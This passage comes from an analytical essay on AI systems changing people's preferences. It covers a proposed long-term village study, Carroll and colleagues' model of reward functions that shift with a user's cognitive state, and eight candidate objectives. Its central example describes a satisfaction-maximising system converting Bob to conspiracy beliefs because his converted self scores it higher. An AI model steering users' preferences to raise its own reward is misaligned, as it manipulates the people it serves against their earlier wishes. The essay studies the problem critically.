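2. **Compare several kinds of assistant.** Some villages could have one trained on users' satisfaction and others one trained without that reward. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, went further and varied how strongly an AI system sought a relationship with its users over 20 daily sessions. If a stronger dose produces a larger change, the assistant is more likely to be the cause.
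3. **Measure values repeatedly.** Before the assistants arrive and every six months afterwards, people would say what matters most to them and make choices with real costs, such as giving up a Saturday to help a neighbour. They would get the same accurate information before each choice, so that differences in belief explain less of the result.
4. **Record the earlier self's opinion.** At the start, people would describe the changes in themselves that they would welcome and those they would dread. The researchers could then identify people who had changed in a way they once dreaded and no longer minded, whom a search for regret would miss.
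5. **Stop, and keep measuring.** After five years, some villages would go without the assistants for a year, to show which changes persist.

The main results would have different consequences for the control standard:

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Villages with and without assistants want much the same things | Preference shaping is weak, and the repairs are probably sufficient |
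| They differ, but the difference fades during the year without assistants | Regular breaks could protect people's ability to notice mistakes |
| They differ, and the difference remains | Safeguards have to work before the change, because waiting won't undo it |
| Both groups change by a similar amount | Either something else changed everyone, or the comparison villages were not really free of AI influence |

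The last result is the hardest to avoid. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes an earlier study in which researchers encouraged 89 people to talk to a chatbot every day while 60 others used the internet and AI as usual. That comparison is sensible for measuring the effect of *more* chatbot use, but much less useful for measuring the effect of AI as such. Similarly, villagers without assistants would still read news that AI systems had helped write, and some would buy an assistant.

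The study would face other obstacles. No ethics committee should let researchers assign people to a manipulative assistant for five years, so the study could test only products that people might reasonably use anyway. Withholding a useful assistant would also deprive people of its benefits, which matter most where doctors and teachers are scarce. People who dislike what the assistant is doing to them may drop out, which would bias the surveys towards those who are content. The technology will also change. Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments in early 2026 already used a model from November 2024, and a five-year study would report on systems that hardly anyone still used.

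The comparison group is also shrinking. Ibrahim and colleagues cite surveys in which 12 per cent of American teenagers and over 20 per cent of young adults use chatbots for personal support. Even without the villages, governments could now interview several thousand people, including children who haven't yet used an assistant, about what they value and how they would not want to change. The interviews wouldn't show what caused any later change, but nobody will be able to conduct them once everyone has grown up with AI.

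## Whether any standard can avoid judging which influence is acceptable

Even a perfect study of how AI systems change people might show that assistants had caused villagers to care less about privacy and more about gardening, but it would not show whether either change was acceptable. Carroll and colleagues argue that nobody can say what an AI system should aim at without judging which changes are acceptable, because the system's actions help determine the preferences it is supposed to serve. If the same is true of standards for judging the AI transition, people who disagree about good and bad influence can't avoid that disagreement by choosing a different standard.

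### A judge who can change

Developers usually describe an AI system's task with a model that has four parts: the states the world can be in, the actions the system can take, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward function, which gives each step a score. The reward function normally stays fixed. Carroll and colleagues let it change. Their model is

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩,

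where S is the set of states of the world, A is the set of actions, and Θ is the set of "cognitive states" that the person could reach. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that the person would give, when in cognitive state θ, to an action *a* that takes the world from *s* to *s′*. The transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probability that an action produces a particular new world and a particular new cognitive state. A single action can therefore bring Alice a burger and make her mind burgers less.

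A cognitive state includes beliefs, moods and biases as well as preferences, because methods for learning what people want mix these together. For example, a method built on the assumption that everyone plays chess well would classify a poor player as trying to lose.

Each version of a person can judge any step, including steps that happen while she is in a different cognitive state. For example, a man has opinions when sober about what his friends should do when he is drunk. Even if θ were moved so that the model listed drunkenness among the facts about the world and kept one reward function, somebody would still have to decide whether the score for a drunken evening comes from the drunk man or the sober one.

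Let E_θ(π) be the total score that self θ would expect to give if the system followed policy π. As with the would-be poet, a case is normatively ambiguous if no policy is best for every self, which means that there is no π such that

E_θ(π) = max over π′ of E_θ(π′), for every θ in Θ.

If some policy is best for every self, it doesn't matter whose scores the system uses. Otherwise, the choice of scores affects which policy the system picks, and nothing in the model determines whose scores to use.

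### Bob and the conspiracy videos

Bob's AI system can show him conspiracy videos or do nothing. One step of videos makes him a believer, and one step without them turns him back. He would give these scores:

| | System does nothing | System shows videos |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob wants the system to never show him the videos, even if he somehow became a believer, while Converted Bob wants it to always show them. No policy satisfies both, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

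Suppose the system maximises Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each moment. He starts as natural Bob, so he hates the first video. After that, converted Bob does the scoring:

| | Convert Bob | Leave him alone |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | −100 | 10 |
| Step 2 | 100 | 10 |
| Total after two steps | 0 | 20 |
| Step 3 | 100 | 10 |
| Total after three steps | 100 | 30 |

A system that looks two steps ahead leaves Bob alone, but one that looks three steps ahead converts him. Over H steps, converting him yields a total reward of 100(H − 1) − 100, while leaving him alone yields 10H. Conversion loses 100 on the first step but gains 100 on every later step, because the system has turned Bob from someone who hates the videos into someone who loves them.

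A stronger objection from natural Bob would delay this but not prevent it. If he rated the first video at −1,000, conversion would win from 13 steps onwards instead of three. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two selves, predictable effects and a change that can't be undone. If the person's average satisfaction per step after the change can exceed the best average available without it, every policy that maximises felt satisfaction over a long enough period brings about the change.

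Defenders of felt satisfaction could reply that the numbers are unfair to natural Bob. If he dreads becoming a believer, his objection should grow with the number of years he would spend as one. Carroll and colleagues answer that converted Bob could then raise his own scores in response, natural Bob could raise his again, and so on without end. Adding the two Bobs' scores also assumes that they use the same scale, which philosophers and economists dispute.

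Felt satisfaction can even favour a change that every self opposes. In another of their examples, a person's original self gives a score of 5 when the system does nothing and 0 when it influences him, while his influenced self gives 25 and 20. Both selves would rather the system did nothing. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 15, but influencing him twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because the influenced self gives higher scores whatever the system does.

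### Eight ways to choose the judge

The sum of felt satisfaction is one of eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare. In the table, R(θ, t) is the score that self θ gives to step *t*, θₜ is the person's actual self at that step, θ₀ is the original self, θ_H is the final self, and π₀ is the policy of doing nothing. P₀(θₜ = θ) is the probability that the person's self at step *t* would be θ under π₀. Where chance is involved, the system maximises the average.

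| Objective | What the system maximises | Verdict on Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σₜ R(θₜ, t) | Convert him, given three steps or more | Pays for replacing a critic with an admirer |
| Final reward | Σₜ R(θ_H, t) | Convert him, even with only one step | Ignores every earlier self |
| Initial reward | Σₜ R(θ₀, t) | Leave him alone, unless he starts as a believer | Locks in old preferences, good or bad |
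| Natural shifts reward | Σₜ Σ_θ P₀(θₜ = θ) · R(θ, t) | Leave him alone | Gives up on improvements that need the system's help |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σₜ R(θₜ, t), using only policies that leave the course of θ as it would be under π₀ | Leave him alone | Forbids good influence as well as bad |
| Myopic reward | R(θₜ, t), one step at a time | Leave him alone, unless he is already a believer | Overlooks later harm, and can still favour quick tricks |
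| Privileged reward | Σₜ R(θ*, t) for one chosen self θ* | Depends on which Bob is chosen | Somebody has to choose |
| Unanimous improvement over inaction | Any π with E_θ(π) ≥ E_θ(π₀) for every θ, if no other such policy is better for one self and worse for none | Leave him alone | One dissenting self can block everything |

Several objectives give the right result in Bob's case but the wrong one in others. One such case is a man who longs to be a poet but would hate the life. The best policy by his initial preferences is to make him a poet and keep him one, although he would then score every step at −10. Natural shifts reward favours the same policy, because he would have kept his ambition without the system. So an objective that scores by preferences the system did not create can still favour changing him.

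Making a system short-sighted is not a reliable protection either. A clickbait headline pleases a reader now and leaves her disillusioned later, so a system that considers only the present step will choose it. It can also be hard to tell whether a system is short-sighted. Suppose a video service picks each video by how long it expects the whole session to last, and keeps retraining on the results. Carroll and colleagues show that, if its predictions are accurate enough, it ends up choosing as if it had planned the session from the start.

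The paper's own proposal, unanimous improvement over inaction, allows influence as long as every self the person could become would rate the result at least as highly as inaction. In its example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Each future self would prefer its own career, but all of Taylor's possible selves agree that staying undecided is worst. The system may therefore encourage either career, and nobody has to compare one self's scores with another's.

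An AI system can't meet this objective by changing people, because every self it could produce has a say, whether or not the system produces it. This is an advantage over the other attempts to use people's own preferences. But the rule becomes stricter as the system becomes more capable. An assistant that can make only small changes to Alice has to satisfy a few slightly different Alices. A superintelligent one might be able to turn her into almost anyone, including someone who would object to whatever it did, and that possible Alice's veto would rule out every action. The rule also treats inaction as safe, so the system wouldn't help a drinker whose drunken self would rather be left alone.

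### Matching the objectives to the standards

These objectives specify what a single AI system should pursue, whereas a success standard is used to judge a whole transition, so matching the two is an interpretation. Carroll and colleagues make only one such comparison, remarking that Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition resembles privileged reward.

Final reward corresponds to ex post endorsement, since the people who exist at the end judge everything that came before. This can produce odd results, as in the case of the would-be poet. The best policy by final reward keeps him writing poetry until the last step and then stops encouraging him. His old ambition returns before he judges the outcome, so he judges it as someone who admires poets but no longer has to live as one.

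Privileged reward corresponds to idealised endorsement if θ* is the person after ideal reflection, and to an objective list of goods if the scores come from the list instead of anyone's attitude. Neither version lets a system improve its score merely by making people easier to please, but the result depends entirely on choosing θ* or the list well.

Initial reward corresponds to control by the people alive when the transition starts, with their wishes fixed at that date. Human control also requires that people can change course. If Bob began as a believer and later stopped believing, a system that followed his initial preferences would convert him again. Human control in its ordinary sense is closer to real-time reward, because it depends on whether outcomes match what people want at the time.

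The repairs to control correspond to natural shifts reward and constrained reward, which also face the problem of choosing a baseline. Unanimous improvement extends the requirement that both the earlier and the later self approve. Procedural legitimacy has no counterpart among the eight objectives, because none of them depends on whether a person was changed by argument or by flattery. The model could accommodate it if the record of what happened also described how each change came about.

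### Power that leaves no trace in the record

Non-domination is harder to fit in. Carroll and colleagues consider scores of the form U(ξ), where the history ξ is a complete record of the states of the world, the person's selves and the system's actions. Suppose two housing systems treat a town identically for thirty years. They allocate the same flats, repair the same roofs and evict nobody. The first would need a court order to evict a tenant, while the second could do it at will. Both towns have the same history, so every score of this form gives them the same mark:

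ξ₁ = ξ₂, so U(ξ₁) = U(ξ₂).

By the standard of non-domination, only the second town has a master, because the standard considers what the system could have done and who could have stopped it. For the same reason, republicans could object to a friendly superintelligence even if it had never done anything wrong.

Some of the eight objectives do refer to things that never happened, since they compare the system's conduct with inaction. But non-domination depends on how people would have fared if the system or its owner had turned against them, not if the system had done nothing. A score could count the fact that no court can stop the second system if someone added it to the history. Someone would first have to work out what the system was capable of, though, and a system that had never misbehaved would provide little evidence.

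### The same numbers with a different story

Carroll and colleagues describe a case parallel to Bob's. Diana is tired and on the couch, scrolling through bad news. Her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which leaves her energetic, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. When tired, she rates being nudged −100 and being left alone 10. When energetic, she rates being nudged 100 and being left alone −100, and she wants the trainer to keep nudging her even on days when she will hate it.

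Diana's scores, actions and effects are the same as Bob's. Any objective based only on these numbers that leaves Bob alone must also leave Diana on the couch. Yet many people who would be appalled by Bob's conversion would be glad that somebody got Diana moving.

The example succeeds only if leaving Diana alone would be wrong. If nudging her is merely permissible, a cautious system that leaves both her and Bob alone makes no mistake. Carroll and colleagues assume only for the sake of argument that nudging her is right, and they note that it may be paternalistic. When they assess each objective's advice, they call nudging her hard to judge and leaving her alone more or less acceptable. A five-year-old who hates her reading lessons would be a better comparison with Bob. Suppose that she loses interest whenever the lessons stop, but is delighted with them while they continue and can't bear the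 thought of having missed them. She could give the same scores as Bob, and leaving her alone would clearly be wrong.

So a standard can't get both cases right if it is based only on what each self wants and what changes one self into another. It must also use some other difference between the cases, and there are many candidates. One is that the videos Bob watches contain falsehoods, while the lessons teach the girl something true. Another is that reading will let her question her teachers, while conspiracy theories tend to give believers a reason to distrust anyone who disagrees.

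A critic can fairly object that Carroll and colleagues made the cases identical by leaving these facts out. They accept that their argument depends partly on an incomplete description, but reply that including everything relevant would be very hard in practice, and that methods for learning preferences could easily produce similar numbers for cases as different as Bob's and Diana's. A developer could separate these two cases by recording in the model whether a person believes falsehoods. But deciding which facts belong in the model, such as false beliefs but not the colour of Bob's sofa, already involves a view of what makes influence good or bad.

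Another way to separate the cases is to ask people how they want to change. Bob might accept becoming a believer because of evidence but not because of a stream of videos, while Diana might welcome being pushed. In the current model, a self can score what happens but can't directly score one self replacing another, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that future versions should allow this. That would help in many real cases, but not with the five-year-old, who objects to being turned into a keen reader as firmly as Bob objects to being turned into a believer, and who later approves of the change just as warmly as Bob does.

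### How much the argument proves

The examples of Bob, the poet and the clickbait reader show that each of the eight objectives either encourages bad influence or forbids too much in at least one case. The cases are simple, but an objective that is supposed to be right in every case must be right in these too. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the system knows all the person's possible preferences and how they change. This assumption strengthens their result, because it means that better information about people would not remove the difficulty.

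Showing that eight objectives fail doesn't prove that every objective must, so a ninth might succeed. Economics does have a general impossibility result, Kenneth Arrow's proof that no method of combining several people's rankings of three or more options into one can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) applies his theorem to the competing influences inside a single person. On its account, people either become fanatics who let one influence decide everything, or compromise among conflicting influences. They can compromise, it says, because they often break one of Arrow's conditions, that the choice between two options shouldn't depend on which others are available. Nobody has proved a similar theorem about selves that an AI system can create.

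Whether every standard needs a prior judgment about good influence depends on what "needs" means. In a weak sense the claim is trivially true, because using any standard to judge a population whose wishes have changed implies that the change was acceptable or unacceptable, even if the standard's defenders have never thought about influence. Under ex post endorsement, all influence that ends in approval is acceptable, and under hedonism, all influence that makes people feel better is acceptable.

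The strongest version of the claim is that any standard must be built on a list of acceptable kinds of influence. Welfare is a counterexample. Someone using an objective list of goods that includes health and knowledge can judge Bob's conversion bad because it leaves him believing falsehoods, and the trainer's influence on Diana good because it leaves her fitter. They need a view of what is good for people, but not a theory of influence. They do have to accept the list's results, though. If the trainer had got Diana off the couch by inventing an alarming heart scan, they would have to approve as long as her gain in health outweighed whatever the list counted against being deceived.

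Non-domination also avoids judging which influence is acceptable, because it depends on who holds power and doesn't require ranking anyone's preferences. But this means it leaves much influence unjudged, as with Alice's assistant, and a society that used it as its only test would allow that influence.

The examples support a claim between these two. Any standard that gives the right answer about both Bob and the five-year-old must contain a moral judgment that doesn't come from their preferences, because their preferences match. That judgment may be about the means of influence or the goods that result. A standard of human control therefore can't stay neutral about what people should want and still condemn the cases in which AI has gone wrong.

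Researchers have to make the same judgment even in work meant to be purely technical. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines people's decisions about who should receive a donated kidney and finds that some participants' moral preferences shift over time. If a shift reflects someone working out what she thinks, a system should give her later answers more weight, but if it is random, the system should smooth it away. The two cases need different statistical methods, so a researcher has to decide which changes are "legitimate" before choosing one. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) makes the judgment less openly. It takes the problem raised by Carroll and colleagues to be that systems gain from acting against users' true preferences, but in Bob's case the disagreement is about which preferences are the true ones.

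An AI system could still behave acceptably. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose preferences change without a theory of which version of the friend to obey. A friend who pulls Diana off the couch will sometimes be wrong, and she can tell him so afterwards. An AI system that makes the same decision for ten million people needs somebody to check its judgment more formally.

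### Judging in advance

If people make the judgment before a system has influenced them, the system can't have shaped it. On the first day, Alice could have said which changes she would welcome. A society could do the same by fixing criteria early. Kanwal and Tran propose that people's values should develop coherently and on the basis of fact, with limits on manipulation, in ways that leave later choices open and that people endorse on reflection.

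But people who judge before AI arrives can be badly wrong. A parliament in 1950, for example, might well have banned machines from making wives discontented with housework. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholarship showing that unequal power shapes people's wishes about work, care and obedience, so not all the wishes people have before AI arrives deserve protection.

Rules about the means of influence have probably remained sensible for longer than rules about its results. The 1950 parliament would have been wrong about housework, but a ban on deceiving people to change their minds would still seem reasonable today. Such rules also require less foresight. Legislators could decide now that no assistant may earn a higher score when a user gives up a goal she asked it to protect. This rule would have applied to Alice's assistant without anyone having to decide whether salad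 is better than burgers. A ban on false claims would apply to many of Bob's videos. But neither rule would cover a technique that nobody has thought of yet, and people who have lived with the systems for years will need to interpret words such as "manipulation".

Regular review is a limited remedy because the people consulted may already have been changed by the influence under review. Carroll and colleagues make this point about systems that periodically relearn a user's preferences. Once Bob is a believer, he will confirm that he wants more videos. A society could reduce the danger by making permissions expire. If a company may use a certain kind of influence for five years and then needs a new vote, the permission will lapse if the public is indifferent, though an enthusiastic public would still renew it.

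### Judging from outside

People the system has not influenced can judge later, when the results are known. Societies already let outsiders judge other people's preferences. As Kanwal and Tran observe, schools deliberately teach tolerance and fairness, public health campaigns try to change people's wish to smoke, and doctors distinguish a patient's autonomous refusal from one caused by coercion or illness.

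The medical example is the most useful, because a doctor who assesses a patient's capacity checks whether the patient can understand the facts, weigh them and reach a decision, not whether the decision is wise. A patient who passes may refuse a treatment that would save his life. An outside panel could examine Bob in the same way, by showing him evidence against his favourite theory and seeing whether he can take it in. It might find that he no longer can, and it would not need to share natural Bob's opinion of conspiracy theorists to reach that finding. Final Alice would probably pass, since she can state the risks of fried food and weigh them by her own values. A panel that wanted to object to her case would have to judge those values as well as her reasoning, and she could reasonably question its right to do so.

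At present, the outsiders who decide are often the developers, because choosing what to reward a system for also means choosing which of a user's selves it will serve. Developers are poorly placed to make that choice, since Carroll and colleagues warn that commercial pressure will often work against users' well-being, and they found no safe objective even for a developer who cared only about well-being. An outside judge should at least have nothing to gain from Bob's viewing habits.

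### Judging by those affected

People who live with a change know things about it that nobody else does, and they have the best claim to decide how they live. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that, besides getting what they appear to want, people need real options, an understanding of the consequences, the ability to refuse or leave, the ability to revise their aims, and a part in governing the systems that structure their choices. It warns that an AI delegate could carry out a person's stated aim while gradually reducing their ability to revise it.

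On this view, the people affected may judge an influence only if it has left them able to judge. This condition rules out the crudest kinds of influence. But somebody has to decide whether Bob, after his conversion, can still revise his aims, and Bob's own answer can't settle that because he will say he can either way.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want stakeholders to negotiate norms, which would be set separately for each type of system. Pupils, parents and teachers could decide how an AI tutor may influence a child's tastes, and patients and doctors could do the same for a diet assistant. This makes the judgment easier because nobody has to define good influence in general. It also separates whether an answer meets a norm from whether somebody likes it, which developers often confuse. For example, Alice could like being soothed and still agree that a diet assistant shouldn't do it.

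The change also affects people who have not changed themselves. Bob's sister has to live with his new beliefs although she has never watched the videos, and Alice's daughter may end up caring for Alice. Such relatives know the person well and remember what he or she was like before, but they also have interests of their own. A husband might be delighted with an assistant that made his wife less inclined to argue. Relatives are therefore more useful for describing how someone has changed than for deciding whether the influence was acceptable.

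The answer also depends on when officials ask the person who has changed. In the model, Bob reverts to his natural self after one step without the videos. If officials ask for his opinion at the end of a month of viewing, converted Bob answers and approves. If they ask after a month's break, natural Bob answers, and he may be horrified now that he remembers what believing was like. Both surveys would be honest and consult the person most affected, but whoever set the date would have chosen which Bob answered. The officials should therefore set the date, and decide whether a break comes before it, while natural Bob can still object to the arrangements.
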